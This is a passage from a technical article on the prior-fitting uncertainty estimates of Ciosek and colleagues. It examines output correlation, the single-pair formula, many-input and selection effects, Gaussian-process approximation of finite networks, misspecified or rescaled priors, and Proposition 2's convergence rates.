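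Lemma 2 assumes nothing about this correlation, so it must cover the worst case, in which all M outputs rise and fall together. Its formula therefore contains B but not M, and one pair with 512 outputs gets the same margin of 26 as one pair with a single output. Pairs with independent random weights and separately trained predictors are independent, so all B of them count in the formula.

The opposite extreme, r = 0, holds in the infinite-width theory of Zanger and colleagues, where the outputs are independent. Real networks are somewhere in between. One example is a random network with one hidden layer of 128 rectified linear units, each of which outputs its input if positive and zero otherwise. Every output of the network is a separate random weighted sum of the same 128 values. The weights are independent, so the outputs are uncorrelated. But if the 128 values are small at some input,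 all the outputs tend to be small there, so their squares are correlated. With Gaussian weights, no bias terms and a predictor that outputs zero, r is about 0.018 for this network. Its 512 outputs are equivalent to about 49 independent ones, and even an unlimited number would be equivalent to only about 54. Doubling the width roughly doubles this limit.

Only the squares of the outputs vary together, so checking that the outputs are uncorrelated would miss this effect. Widening the hidden layer or adding pairs would help, but adding outputs to the same layer soon stops helping. The calculation covers an untrained predictor far from the data. Training may raise or lower the correlation, because it also changes the predictor's shared layers.

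An experiment by Zanger and colleagues bears on this indirectly. Using two-layer networks of several widths, they trained one predictor with 512 outputs on ten training points in three dimensions and compared its errors at 5,000 test points with the variance among 512 separately trained networks. The two measures agreed more closely, in ranking and in scale, as the width grew. Some disagreement would remain even if the theory were exact, because each measure is based on 512 samples and so has a random error of about 6%. We would expect closer agreement if the outputs became more independent with width, but the experiment doesn't isolate that cause, since the networks' average behaviour also approaches its limit. Zanger and colleagues leave the finite-width case open.

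A user can estimate r for a particular architecture by training, say, 50 pairs and measuring how much the average error varies between them at a few inputs. If one pair's average over 512 outputs varies as much as an average over ten independent errors would, those outputs should count as ten. After training 50 pairs for this estimate, the user might as well keep them all.

### The practical formula with one pair

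Ciosek and colleagues' algorithm replaces Lemma 2's margin with β v̂_σ(x*), a multiple of the measured spread between pairs. This is sensible with many pairs, but with few pairs the measured spread is unreliable, and with one pair it disappears.

If B = 1, the average σ̂²_μ(x*) is the error of the only pair. The deviation of that pair from the average is zero, so v̂_σ(x*) = 0 and the final estimate is

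σ̂²(x*) = max(0, σ̂²_μ(x*) − σ²_A).

With only one prior (B = 1), the safety margin is zero whatever the value of β, so raising β does not make the estimate more cautious. If σ²_A is positive, the formula subtracts it from the raw error and adds nothing, so the estimate is lower than the raw error. The paper's experiments on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, include results with B = 1.

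With two pairs and β = 1, the average plus the spread equals the larger of the two errors. For scalar outputs with Gaussian errors and no excess, both errors, and therefore the larger one, are below the posterior variance about 47% of the time (ignoring the subtraction of σ²_A). Without the spread term, the estimate would be below the posterior variance 63% of the time. The spread term helps, but it adds little when both errors are close to zero, which is when the user needs it most, because the errors are then also close to each other.

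With many pairs, the formula adds more margin than sampling error requires. The uncertainty of the average falls as B grows, but v̂_σ measures the spread between individual pairs, which doesn't. For scalar outputs, Gaussian errors and β = 1, the estimate before subtraction settles at about 2.4 times the expected error as B grows. With 512 independent outputs per pair, it settles at about 1.06 times the expected error. β therefore doesn't correspond to a fixed confidence level, since β = 1 adds no margin with one pair but about 140% with many scalar pairs.

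When B = 1 but M is large, the user could use the spread among outputs in place of the missing spread among pairs. The user could compute the standard deviation of the 512 squared errors, divide it by the square root of the effective number of independent outputs, and add a multiple of the result. This restores a margin but requires a value for r, which a single pair doesn't provide.

### Many inputs, and inputs chosen for their low uncertainty

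The results so far apply to a single test input, fixed before the prior networks are drawn. The probability 1 − δ is over that draw, not over repeated use of the trained networks. Once the networks are trained, the estimate at a given input never changes, so if it is too low, it will be too low every time that input appears. It is also likely to be too low at nearby inputs, because the errors vary smoothly.

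A system that evaluates 1,000 inputs with a failure probability of δ = 0.05 at each may have up to 50 failures on average. The probability of at least one failure is at most the sum of the probabilities at each input (the union bound). Setting δ to 0.05/1,000 therefore keeps the probability of any failure at or below 5%, even if the failures are strongly dependent.

How much the margin must grow to cover many inputs depends on its type. Chebyshev's margin grows with the square root of the number of inputs, so Lemma 2's margin rises from 26 for one pair to about 820 for 1,000 inputs. The chi-squared factor grows far more slowly. For 1,000 inputs it is about 13 with ten samples and 1.3 with 512, and for a million inputs it is still only about 1.4 with 512 samples. With several hundred independent Gaussian errors, a small factor is therefore enough to cover a long list of inputs.

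The problem is harder when a system selects inputs because their reported uncertainty is low. Suppose 1,000 inputs all have a posterior variance of 1, the errors in their estimates are independent, and the system acts alone wherever the estimate from ten samples is at most λ = 0.5. It then acts alone at about 110 inputs, or 11%. The posterior variance is above the threshold at every one of these, so the failure rate is 100% among the inputs where the system acts alone, even though it is only about 11% across all inputs.

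Multiplying the estimates by 2.5, which gives 95% confidence at each input, reduces the 110 to about three, all of which are still mistakes. The guarantee limits how often estimates are too low among all inputs, but not among those that pass the threshold. How much this matters depends on the other inputs. If 900 of the 1,000 were familiar, with a posterior variance of 0.01, and only 100 had a variance of 1, about 11 of the 100 would pass without the multiplication, and mistakes would make up about 1% of the decisions the system makes alone. In a new environment, where most inputs are unfamiliar, the share of mistakes could be close to 100%.

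The union bound still applies when the user chooses inputs from a list fixed before the networks were drawn. If all 1,000 corrected estimates are at least the posterior variance at their inputs, then so is the estimate at any input the user chooses from the list, including the one with the lowest estimate. The bound doesn't cover an input found by searching for low uncertainty, since the search may go through far more candidates than any list contains.

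Such a search can undo the advantage of having many outputs. A colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 adjustable numbers, while setting 512 errors to zero imposes only 512 conditions. There may therefore be an unfamiliar image for which all 512 errors are almost zero, and an optimiser might find it by following the gradient of the error, even though a randomly chosen image would almost never have this property. An attacker could run this search deliberately, and a planning algorithm that penalises uncertain states runs a version of it in normal use.

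Selection can also enter through the training data. In the driving system of Biré and colleagues, described earlier, the human supplies new examples only where the error exceeds the threshold. Where the error is low by chance, the human adds no examples and the estimate goes uncorrected. Proposition 1 assumes that the training inputs X are fixed independently of the prior networks, but here they depend on the prior networks' outputs at inputs that never enter X.

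A user can restore the guarantee by choosing inputs with one set of pairs and then checking them with a second set, whose random weights played no part in the choice. With respect to the second set, the chosen inputs are fixed in advance, so the union bound has to cover only the inputs that the user checks. The second set can be used this way only once, because if the user keeps searching until an input passes both checks, both sets have influenced the selection and the next check needs new pairs.

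## What if the prior is not Gaussian, or is the wrong prior?

Proposition 1 assumes that the prior network is a draw from a Gaussian process. A real random network has finitely many units and is only approximately such a draw, so the proposition holds only approximately for it. Even where the proposition holds exactly, the prior may be wrong. If the true function looks nothing like a draw from the prior, the Bayesian posterior can have a small variance around a wrong prediction, as in the earlier example of straight lines. An uncertainty estimate that matches that variance will then be too low as well.

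### Why wide random networks approach a Gaussian process

The output of a network with one hidden layer is the sum of its hidden units' activations, each multiplied by an independent random weight. Standard initialisation makes the variance of these weights inversely proportional to the number of units, so the sum stays about the same size as the layer widens. By the central limit theorem, a sum of many small independent terms is approximately Gaussian. The outputs at several inputs are sums over the same units, so they are jointly Gaussian in the limit, which is the definition of a GP.

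In a deeper network, the units of later layers share the random layers below them, so they are not independent. Favaro, Hanin and colleagues (2023), in *Quantitative CLTs in Deep Neural Networks*, deal with this by holding every layer except the last one fixed. The output is then a sum of fixed numbers with Gaussian weights, so it is exactly Gaussian at any width. Its covariance is

Σ(x, x′) = C_b + (C_W/N) Σ_j φ(z_j(x)) φ(z_j(x′)),

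where N is the width of the last hidden layer, φ is the activation function, z_j(x) is the input to unit j, C_W/N is the variance of each weight and C_b is the variance of each bias. This covariance depends on the random hidden layers, but it is an average over N units, so it varies less and less as N grows. Once it is effectively constant, the network is a draw from a GP.

The limiting covariance is the NNGP kernel κ, which we can compute one layer at a time. The first layer has covariance C_b + C_W x·x′/d, where d is the number of input coordinates. Each later layer has covariance C_b + C_W E[φ(u)φ(v)], where u and v are jointly Gaussian with the previous layer's covariance.

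A finite random network is therefore a GP with a random covariance function. For a network with one hidden layer of N rectified linear units and no biases, scaled so that the average output variance is 1, the output variance given the hidden layer has a standard deviation of √(5/N) across draws of that layer. At a width of 128 this is about 0.2, so the output variance at an input is typically about 20% above or below average.

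### How far a finite network is from the limit

Radford Neal proved the Gaussian limit for networks with one hidden layer in 1996, and two groups extended it to deep networks in 2018. These results don't give the width a network needs for the Gaussian approximation to be accurate. *Non-asymptotic approximations of neural networks by Gaussian processes* (Eldan, 2021) gave early bounds on the approximation error for the whole random function at finite width. Favaro and colleagues later proved bounds that shrink faster with width than any earlier ones.

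| What is compared with the GP | Upper bound shrinks like | Extra width needed to halve the bound |
|---|---|---|
| Output at one input | 1/width | 2 times |
| Outputs at a fixed finite set of inputs | 1/√width | 4 times |
| The whole function on a bounded region | 1/width^(1/8) | 256 times |

The rows use different measures of distance, so the table compares only the rates. For one input, the measure is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event. A matching lower bound shows that this rate cannot be improved. The other two rates may be slower than the true ones. For finite sets, Favaro and colleagues conjecture a rate of 1/width, and they report that Dario Trevisan has since proved it for the Wasserstein distance, which is small when draws from the two distributions can be paired so that the paired values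 are close on average.

*Student-t Processes as Infinite-Width Limits of Posterior Bayesian Neural Networks* (Caporali, Favaro and Trevisan, 2025) restates an earlier bound by Basteri and Trevisan as a constant times the sum of 1/√width over the hidden layers. A layer of ten units contributes ten times as much to this sum as a layer of a thousand, so one narrow layer can dominate the bound even if the others are wide.

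The weights need not be Gaussian. *Finite-Dimensional Gaussian Approximation for Deep Neural Networks* (Ross, 2025) proves Wasserstein bounds for independent weights from general distributions with finite moments, including the uniform distributions that many software libraries use. The layers may widen at any relative rates, and the activation function only needs a bounded slope. The usual central limit theorem, however, requires weights with finite variance. *Posterior Inference on Shallow Infinitely Wide Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) treats weights with unbounded variance, for which widening the network does not produce the usual Gaussian limit.

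Users cannot tell from these bounds whether 128 units are enough, because the constants in front of the rates are mostly unknown. The constants also depend on the number of inputs. In the finite-set bound of Favaro and colleagues, the constant may grow as the number of inputs to the power 65/24, so going from 10 inputs to 100 could raise it about 500-fold. They describe the exponent as an artefact of the proof technique, but a posterior variance involves every training input, so dependence on the number of inputs still matters here.

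The limit keeps the dataset fixed while the network widens. *Exact posterior distributions of wide Bayesian neural networks* (2020) showed that the posterior, like the prior, converges in this setting. In practice, there are often more training points than units in a layer. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, and layers commonly have a few hundred or a few thousand units. *A statistical mechanics framework for Bayesian deep neural networks* (2022) studies networks with one hidden layer and about as many training points as hidden units. Its calculation suggests that a Student-t distribution replaces the Gaussian in that case.

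### How labels change the posterior variance

A Student-t process shows what goes wrong when the covariance is random. Each function drawn from it is a draw from a GP, multiplied everywhere by the same random factor. *Student-t Processes as Alternatives to Gaussian Processes* (Shah, Wilson and Ghahramani, 2014) shows that if the square of this factor has an inverse-gamma distribution, the result is the same process as one obtained from a far more elaborate prior over entire covariance functions. A parameter ν > 2 controls how much the factor varies. Small values of ν often produce extreme functions, and the process approaches a GP as ν grows.

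A Bayesian with this prior doesn't know the factor and has to infer it from the labels. If the labels are larger than expected, the factor is probably large, and the function is then likely to be far from its posterior mean at new inputs too. For n noise-free labels, the posterior variance is

[(ν + β − 2)/(ν + n − 2)] σ²_X(x*), with β = yᵀ k(X, X)⁻¹ y.

Here σ²_X(x*) is the posterior variance of the GP with the same covariance function, and β measures how large the labels are relative to the prior. (This β is unrelated to the weight β in the algorithm.) For uncorrelated labels with a prior variance of 1, β is the sum of their squares. For correlated labels, it also measures roughness. If the values at two training points have a correlation of 0.8, labels of 1 and 1 give β ≈ 1.1, while labels of 1 and −1 give β = 10, because this prior rarely produces opposite values at such similar inputs.

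The expected value of β under the prior is n. With ν = 5 and n = 10, typical labels (β = 10) give a factor of 13/13 = 1, so the posterior variance equals the GP's. Surprising labels with β = 40 give 43/13, or about 3.3, and very small labels with β = 1 give 4/13, or about 0.3. About 2.5% of datasets from this Student-t process have β above 40, compared with about one in 59,000 if the prior were Gaussian.

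The method of fitting prior networks never uses the real labels, so its estimate is the same in all these cases. If the prior functions come from this Student-t process and the predictor outputs the posterior mean, the expected error is σ²_X(x*). This equals the posterior variance averaged over datasets, as Lemma 1 requires, but the estimate can be too low for a particular dataset. For example, if σ²_X(x*) = 0.3 and β = 40, the correct posterior variance is about 0.99, so a system that uses the estimate and asks for help above 0.5 would fail to ask when it should. The posterior variance exceeds the average in about 30% of datasets from this prior. The estimate is therefore amortized conservative but not strictly conservative.

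A user who knows ν and can compute β can correct the estimate by multiplying it by the factor. The factor is a weighted average of 1 and β/n, with weights ν − 2 and n, so in a large dataset the labels almost entirely determine the scale. But computing β exactly requires inverting the n × n covariance matrix, the slow step that fitting networks was supposed to avoid.

At a single input, an ordinary random network with 128 rectified linear units has about the same fourth moment as a Student-t variable with ν ≈ 55. If its covariance varied only by a common factor, β = 40 with ten training points would raise the posterior variance by a factor of about 1.5 instead of 3.3. With 1,000 training points, the labels would matter much more, because their weight would be about 1,000 and the prior's only 53. This agrees with the finding that the Gaussian description fails when the number of training points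 is comparable to the width, since the matching ν grows in proportion to the width.

The comparison is rough because the covariance of a real network changes shape as well as scale, and its output variance takes extreme values less often than under the inverse-gamma distribution. Very large labels should therefore have less effect than the formula predicts. Labels typical of the prior are much less of a problem. With a large dataset, they would change the posterior variance by about 20% in either direction at this width.

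Random output scales can also be a deliberate modelling choice. Caporali and colleagues give the last-layer variance and the label-noise variance a common inverse-gamma distribution, and prove that the posterior converges to a Student-t process as the hidden layers widen. Their proof requires the distribution's scale parameter to exceed a multiple of the sum of the squared labels, where the multiple is between 1.5 and 2. Under this condition the labels can raise the numerator of the posterior scale by at most a third, so the theorem doesn't cover the more extreme cases in the example, although the limiting formula has the same form.

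Fisher and Marzouk (2025), in *Can Bayesian Neural Networks Make Confident Predictions?*, study changes in shape. They drew 200,000 candidate hidden layers at random and put a Gaussian prior on the output weights. Each candidate gives a Gaussian prediction, and the full posterior is a mixture of these predictions, weighted towards candidates that fit the labels well. The mixture's variance is the average variance of its components plus the variance of their means, and the labels affect both parts. With ten-dimensional inputs, as many as 98% of the candidates contributed noticeably for some network sizes. With higher-dimensional inputs and about as many training points as hidden units, often only one did.

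In a second construction, they chose hidden layers that explain the training labels equally well but predict differently elsewhere. The predictive variance then grew as the dataset, the width and the input dimension increased in proportion. Such a prior is very different from ordinary random initialisation, so the result isn't evidence that Ciosek and colleagues' estimates fail to concentrate. But it does show that concentration also depends on the prior, because an estimate that stays above the posterior variance can't shrink to zero unless that variance does.

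### What survives without Gaussianity

For a finite network, a user could compare the estimate with either of two quantities, which differ when the prior is not Gaussian. The first is the posterior variance of a Bayesian who has the exact network prior, for which only the amortized bound is certain to hold. The second is the GP formula σ²_X(x*), which we can compute for any function with a known covariance.

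In general, the GP formula gives no guarantee for a non-Gaussian prior, even on average. Suppose the value a at the training point is a standard Gaussian and the value at the test point is (a² − 1)/√2. The two values are uncorrelated and both have variance 1, so the GP formula gives a posterior variance of 1. But a predictor that has learned how the test value depends on a makes no error.

This failure can occur only if the predictor depends nonlinearly on the training outputs. The GP formula gives the smallest expected squared error that any linear rule can achieve, and a linear rule's expected squared error depends only on means and covariances. So if the predictor's output is a weighted sum of the values f(X), with weights that don't depend on f, its expected squared error is at least σ²_X(x*) whether or not f is Gaussian. Very wide predictors trained by gradient descent behave this way,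 except that their random initialisation contributes an independent term, which only adds to the error.

For a prior network with one hidden layer and Gaussian weights, the covariance equals κ at every width because the inputs to the hidden units are exactly Gaussian. With a linear predictor, such a network satisfies the inequality against the GP formula without any finite-width approximation. Deeper networks have a small covariance error that vanishes as they widen. The GP comparison is therefore more robust than the theorem's assumption suggests, but the GP's posterior variance can't be assumed to equal a narrow network's own posterior variance.

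### A correct theorem about the wrong Bayesian

Now let the prior be exactly Gaussian, so that Proposition 1 holds in full, and ask how far off the actual prediction is. In the noise-free one-point example, the Bayesian predicts 0.8 times the training label, with a posterior variance of 0.36. If the true function comes from a different GP, with variance s² and correlation ρ, the expected squared error of this prediction is

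s²(1 − 1.6ρ + 0.64).

| True function | Expected squared error | Posterior variance under the assumed prior |
|---|---|---|
| As the prior assumes (s = 1, ρ = 0.8) | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Smoother (s = 1, ρ = 0.95) | 0.12 | 0.36 |
| Rougher (s = 1, ρ = 0.3) | 1.16 | 0.36 |
| Three times as large (s = 3, ρ = 0.8) | 3.24 | 0.36 |

The decomposition from Lemma 1 explains the rough case. A Bayesian with the correct prior would multiply the label by 0.3 and have a posterior variance of 0.91. Multiplying by 0.8 instead adds (0.8 − 0.3)² = 0.25, which brings the error to 1.16. Ignoring the label would give a smaller error of 1. A predictor that copies the training value has an expected error of 0.40 on the prior network, which satisfies Proposition 1 but is about a third of the real error.

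More data can worsen the overconfidence caused by a wrong prior. Suppose a test point lies halfway between two training points a distance h apart. The assumed covariance at distance d is exp(−d²/2), which describes very smooth functions, but the true covariance is exp(−d), which describes jagged ones. At h = 1, the posterior variance is about 0.030 and the actual expected squared error is about 0.49, or 16 times as large. At h = 0.1, the posterior variance is about 0.000003 and the actual error is about 0.05, or 16,000 times as large. The variance shrinks much faster than the error because the assumed prior treats the function as almost perfectly predictable between nearby points. This pair of covariances is an extreme case.

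Two priors can differ even when they have the same kernel. *A Gaussian Process View on Observation Noise and Initialization* (Calvo-Ordoñez, Plenk and colleagues, 2026) describes two other mismatches in the GPs that correspond to trained wide networks. The standard correspondence assumes noise-free labels and a random prior mean. Changes to training like those described earlier can correct both, but the kernel's assumptions about scale and smoothness remain.

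### The scale of the prior network's output

The prior's scale is the easiest assumption to get wrong because it is so easy to change. Multiplying every prior network's output by c multiplies all covariances by c². With noise-free labels, the rescaled function's posterior mean is c times the original, and its posterior variance is c² times the original. If the predictor's outputs also scale by c, its expected error is multiplied by c² too. Both sides of the inequality in Proposition 1 therefore change by the same factor, so it still holds for every c.

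In the one-point example, the predictor that copies the training value has an expected error of 0.004 when c = 0.1 and 40 when c = 10. The posterior variances are 0.0036 and 36. The prediction for the real task doesn't depend on c, because without noise the posterior mean given the real label is always 0.8y. If the true function has variance 1, the expected squared error of that prediction is 0.36 for every c.

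With a fixed threshold, this arbitrary number determines when a system asks for help. Suppose the system uses the exact posterior variance and asks when it exceeds 0.5. With c = 0.1, the variance can't exceed 0.01, so the system never asks. With c = 10, it asks unless the correlation with the training point is at least about 0.9975. Both systems are as cautious as a Bayesian with the same prior, but the prior with c = 0.1 assumes that the function stays close to zero.

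Two details of the algorithm complicate the simple rule. First, the predictor usually starts from its own random function, which doesn't change when the prior networks are rescaled. In the version of the example where this function adds a remainder of 0.36, the expected error is 0.36c² + 0.36. At c = 0.01, the error is about 10,000 times the posterior variance and hardly depends on the prior's scale, because almost all of it is the remainder. Second, subtracting σ²_A can make the reported uncertainty too low, because the inequality applies only to the raw error. If the user rescales the prior by c = 0.1 and keeps σ²_A = 0.25, subtracting 0.25 from expected errors of at most about 0.01 will usually give a reported uncertainty of zero everywhere, including where there are no data.

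Initialisation scale also differs from output scale. In a network of rectified linear units without biases, multiplying the weights of all L layers by c multiplies the output by c^L. With four layers, a tenfold increase in the weights raises the output variance by a factor of 100 million. With an activation function that levels off, such as the hyperbolic tangent, larger weights increase the prior's scale, push more units to their extremes and make the function change more abruptly between inputs.

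Ciosek and colleagues tested initialisation scales from 0.01 to 10 by measuring how well the uncertainty estimates separated familiar images from unfamiliar ones. This measure depends only on the order of the estimates, so multiplying them all by 100 would not change it. Good separation across these scales is therefore useful evidence for someone who wants to flag the most unusual inputs, but it can't show which scale gives estimates that match the size of the errors.

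Held-out labels can correct the scale. If predictions have a mean squared error of 3.24 where the average estimate is 0.36, multiplying all estimates by 9 makes the average match the error. A single factor can't correct a wrong assumption about roughness. In the example with two training points, the necessary factor was 16 when the points were far apart and 16,000 when they were close together, so a factor fitted on sparse data would be a thousand times too small on dense data. Held-out labels also usually come from the same source as the training data, so they give little information about the unfamiliar inputs where the estimate matters most.

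### What a bound on the actual error would need

Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe (2021), in *Practical and Rigorous Uncertainty Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression*, distinguish between the Bayesian uncertainty that GP regression provides and the frequentist bound that a controller with a safety guarantee needs. A frequentist bound holds for the actual function, not just on average over functions from a prior. Earlier rigorous bounds were so conservative that practitioners replaced them with heuristics and lost the guarantee. Fiedler and colleagues derive tighter bounds that a user can compute, and show that certain errors in the model weaken them only gradually.

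Without noise, a short calculation shows what extra knowledge such a bound requires. Let g be the true function and let β again be yᵀ k(X, X)⁻¹ y. If we add the test point and its true value to the dataset, β rises by (g(x*) − μ)²/σ²_X(x*), where μ is the posterior mean at x* before the addition. Suppose we know a number R that β can never exceed for this function, however many inputs we add. Then

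(g(x*) − μ)² ≤ (R − β) σ²_X(x*).

The smallest possible R is the squared norm of g under the kernel, which measures how large and rough g is relative to the prior. In the one-point example with a training label of 1, β is 1 and the prediction is 0.8. If R = 4, the squared error is at most 3 × 0.36 = 1.08, so the true value lies between about −0.24 and 1.84. This bound holds for every function that satisfies the assumption, not only on average.

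Rescaling the prior by c doesn't affect this bound, because it multiplies σ²_X(x*) by c² and divides both β and the squared norm by c². Unlike the posterior variance, the norm depends on the true function's scale. However, no finite dataset can confirm a value of R. A β above R would refute it, but if β is lower, the function could still vary wildly between the training points.

Proposition 1 could still supply part of such a bound. If an estimate, including a suitable margin for sampling error, is at least σ²_X(x*), we can use it in the inequality in place of the posterior variance. The user would also need a defensible R for the kernel κ and a prediction that is the posterior mean under the same kernel. Ordinary gradient descent doesn't provide that prediction because it follows the NTK instead. Noisy labels would require an additional term.

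Assuming a finite R also excludes most functions the Bayesian expects. For functions drawn from the GP, β is about n on average, so for most kernels it grows without limit as data accumulate. The frequentist bound covers functions more regular than typical draws from the prior.

Another approach is to allow for several possible priors. *Mean Square Prediction Error of Misspecified Gaussian Process Models* (2018) derives an upper bound on the prediction error when the true covariance function is unknown, given only a set of candidate covariance functions and ranges for their parameters. In the one-point example, if the variance is 1 and the correlation is between 0.3 and 0.95, the largest expected squared error is 1.16, so the user would report 1.16 instead of 0.36. A wider set covers more possible priors but makes the bound less informative, and the bound is not guaranteed if the true covariance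 lies outside the set.

### Does choosing an architecture justify the prior?

Ciosek and colleagues respond to the concern about a wrong prior by arguing that anyone who uses an architecture has already assumed it suits the task, and that every Bayesian method depends on its prior in the same way. The second point is correct, so this concern is a poor reason to prefer another Bayesian method with an equally arbitrary prior. But the point doesn't make the uncertainty estimate more trustworthy for someone who has to set a threshold on it.

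The argument about architecture works better for shape than for scale. If random networks of some architecture are much smoother than the true function, a trained network of that architecture may also predict badly between the training points, and held-out labels could reveal this. Good predictions are then some evidence that the prior's assumptions about smoothness are reasonable. (The prior networks must have the same architecture as the prediction network for this to count, and the algorithm doesn't require it.)

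Good predictions are not evidence that the scale c is right. In the one-point example, the prediction was 0.8y for every c, while the reported variance ranged from 0.0036 to 36. An engineer who chose an architecture because it predicts well therefore still has to set c by some other means before a threshold such as 0.5 has any relation to the errors the system will make.

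## Must the predictor be able to fit the prior?

The guarantee doesn't require the predictor to fit the prior network well, because a poor fit only raises the estimate further above the Bayesian posterior variance. But the estimate needs a good fit to be useful, since otherwise it stays high even at familiar inputs.

A partly trained predictor in the noise-free one-point example shows how this happens. Suppose the predictor starts at zero everywhere, and gradient descent moves its output at the training point towards the prior network's output a. Zanger and colleagues give an equation for very wide networks in which the error at any input changes at a rate equal to the current training error times the kernel Θ between that input and the training point. Let r be the share of a that the predictor has still to learn, so that it outputs (1 − r)a at the training point. If Θ also has a correlation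 of 0.8 between the two points, the predictor outputs 0.8(1 − r)a at the test point. The expected squared error is then r² at the training point and 0.36 + 0.64r² at the test point.

| Share still to learn (r) | Error at the training point | Error at correlation 0.8 | Error at correlation 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (untrained) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.52 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.37 | 1.00 |
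| 0 (converged) | 0 | 0.36 | 1.00 |

The posterior variances are 0, 0.36 and 1, so the estimates in every row are conservative. The untrained predictor gives the same estimate at all three inputs, so it can't distinguish them. Training lowers the estimate near the data and leaves it unchanged where the data are uninformative. At r = 0.5, a system with a threshold of 0.5 would ask for help at the middle input, where a Bayesian with the same threshold would act alone.

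### What Proposition 2 assumes

Proposition 2 of Ciosek and colleagues is their concentration result. It shows that the estimate goes to zero as the number of training inputs, N, grows, under these main assumptions:

- The training loss, meaning the average squared error on the training inputs, equals the noise variance σ²_A for arbitrarily large datasets.
- The predictors are bounded and Lipschitz, so their outputs stay within fixed limits and change by at most L times the distance between two inputs.
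- The test inputs come from the same distribution as the training inputs.

The assumption about the loss requires a perfect fit when there is no noise, and otherwise requires the predictor to learn the function without fitting the noise. For example, suppose the predictor is trained on N noisy labels at a single input and outputs their average. If the noise variance is 0.25, its expected training loss is 0.25(1 − 1/N), which approaches 0.25 as N grows.

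A predictor can fit the prior perfectly at the training inputs and still be wrong at new ones. Consider a lookup table that returns the prior network's output at each training input and zero everywhere else. Its training loss is zero for every N, but a new photograph almost never matches a stored one exactly, so the error at new inputs stays at the prior variance. The Lipschitz assumption excludes this predictor because its output is discontinuous at the training inputs. The proof also requires a single Lipschitz constant L that works for every dataset size. A network with finite weights and an ordinary activation function is Lipschitz, but its L may grow if fitting more data requires larger weights.

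### From the training error to the error at new inputs

The proof measures how flexible a class of functions is by its Rademacher complexity, R_N. Each of the N training inputs gets a random sign, +1 or −1, and the function in the class that best matches the signs is the one with the largest average of sign times value. R_N is the expected value of that largest average. A class that can match arbitrary signs can also contain functions that are small at the training inputs and large everywhere else.

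1. Consider the squared error of one pair, e(x) = (1/M)‖f(x) − h(x)‖², as a function of the input. If the prior network and the predictor are both bounded and Lipschitz, so is e.
2. A standard result bounds the average of e over new inputs. With probability at least 1 − δ, it is at most the training loss plus 2R_N + c√(ln(1/δ)/2N), where c is the largest value that e can take. The bound holds for all functions in the class at once, so it also covers the error of whichever predictor the training produced.
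3. For Lipschitz functions of K inputs, with K above 2, R_N shrinks like N^(−1/K). The reason is geometric. N points in a unit cube typically lie about N^(−1/K) apart, so a function with slope at most L can rise or fall by only about L·N^(−1/K) between neighbours, and it can't match random signs with larger values than that.
4. As N grows, the added terms vanish and leave the training loss, σ²_A. The algorithm subtracts σ²_A, and the spread between pairs also goes to zero, since the errors of all pairs approach the same value.

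The inequality in step 2 is about the average error over new inputs. If one kind of photograph makes up 1% of the distribution, the average error can be 0.01 even when the error is 1 on every photograph of that kind. Because the error is Lipschitz, it must eventually shrink on those photographs too, but more slowly than the average.

### A rate that barely moves for images

A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, so K = 3,072. Four of the ten classes together contain 20,000 training images, so N^(−1/K) is about 0.997, compared with 1 for a single image.

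| Input dimensions (K) | N^(−1/K) at N = 20,000 | Growth in N needed to halve it |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.037 | 8 times |
| 10 | 0.37 | 1,024 times |
| 100 | 0.91 | about 10^30 times |
| 3,072 | 0.997 | about 10^925 times |

The factor is also multiplied by constants that depend on L and on the size of the outputs. The 20,000 photographs improve this part of the bound by only 0.3%, and the whole bound establishes little more than that bounded networks have bounded errors. Proposition 2 describes the limit, and no conceivable dataset of photographs comes close to it.

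The estimate may still concentrate much faster in practice, because the bound covers every Lipschitz function of 3,072 variables, including ones that vary independently in thousands of directions, and photographs fill only a tiny part of the input space. But even if photographs effectively varied in only 30 directions, the factor at N = 20,000 would still be 0.72, and reducing it to 0.1 would take 10^30 images.

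Measuring the predictor's error is better than bounding it here. The user has the prior network, so they can run both networks on, say, 10,000 held-out, unlabeled photographs from the same source as the training data. The average error on these photographs shows how far the uncertainty estimate has fallen on familiar inputs.

### Inputs from somewhere else

Proposition 2 gives no information about inputs outside the training distribution, where in many cases the estimate should not go to zero. Suppose the training inputs fill an interval more and more densely, and the prior's covariance at distance d is (1 + √3d)e^(−√3d), which describes functions with continuous slopes. Even if the function were known everywhere on the interval, the posterior variance one unit beyond the interval's end would be about 0.67. By Proposition 1, the expected error at that input can't fall below 0.67, however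 many training inputs the interval contains.

Under other priors, such as the one over straight lines, the posterior variance can reach zero outside the data. Proposition 2 doesn't guarantee that the estimate also falls to zero there. A flexible predictor can match a straight line closely on the whole interval and bend away from it just beyond the end. The estimate would then exceed the posterior variance there, however much data the interval contained.

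### Being able to copy the prior and learning to copy it

Ciosek and colleagues give the predictor the prior network's architecture plus some extra layers. If the extra layers can pass values through unchanged, some setting of the predictor's weights reproduces the prior network exactly. Pairs of rectified linear units can do this, since x = max(0, x) − max(0, −x). But the predictor starts from its own random weights, so training still has to reach that setting or another that gives the same outputs on the training inputs.

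In the paper's experiments, training did not always get there. Ciosek and colleagues report a training error of 0.57 ± 0.20 on the four-class set and 0.03 ± 0.02 on a set of 75 images. If the labels are the prior network's exact outputs, the posterior variance at a training input is zero, so all of this training error is excess. How large 0.57 is in absolute terms depends on the scale of the prior network's outputs, but it is 19 times the error on the small set. Proposition 2 assumes that the loss stays at the noise level however large the dataset becomes, and here it went the other way. Two sets don't establish a trend, and longer training might have lowered the larger figure. (The estimates could still separate familiar from unfamiliar photographs, because that requires only a larger error on the unfamiliar ones.)

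In *On the Learnability of Deep Random Networks* (2019), Das, Gollapudi and colleagues distinguish representability, meaning that some network can compute a function, from learnability, meaning that a method such as gradient descent can find that network in reasonable time. They drew "teacher" networks with random Gaussian weights, 512 inputs, 50 units per layer and between 2 and 20 layers, and turned each output into a yes-or-no label. They then trained "student" networks on 10 million examples from each teacher. The students had either the same depth as the teacher or two more layers, which is close to the design Ciosek and colleagues use. They also used the teacher's activation function, except when it was the sign function, which isn't differentiable and was replaced with rectified linear units.

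The students could tell the two labels apart almost perfectly on new inputs when the teacher was shallow, but did no better than chance when it was deep. With sigmoid activations, the score (1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance) dropped abruptly from 0.95 at 11 layers to 0.5 at greater depths. Making the students up to twice as wide did not change the results significantly.

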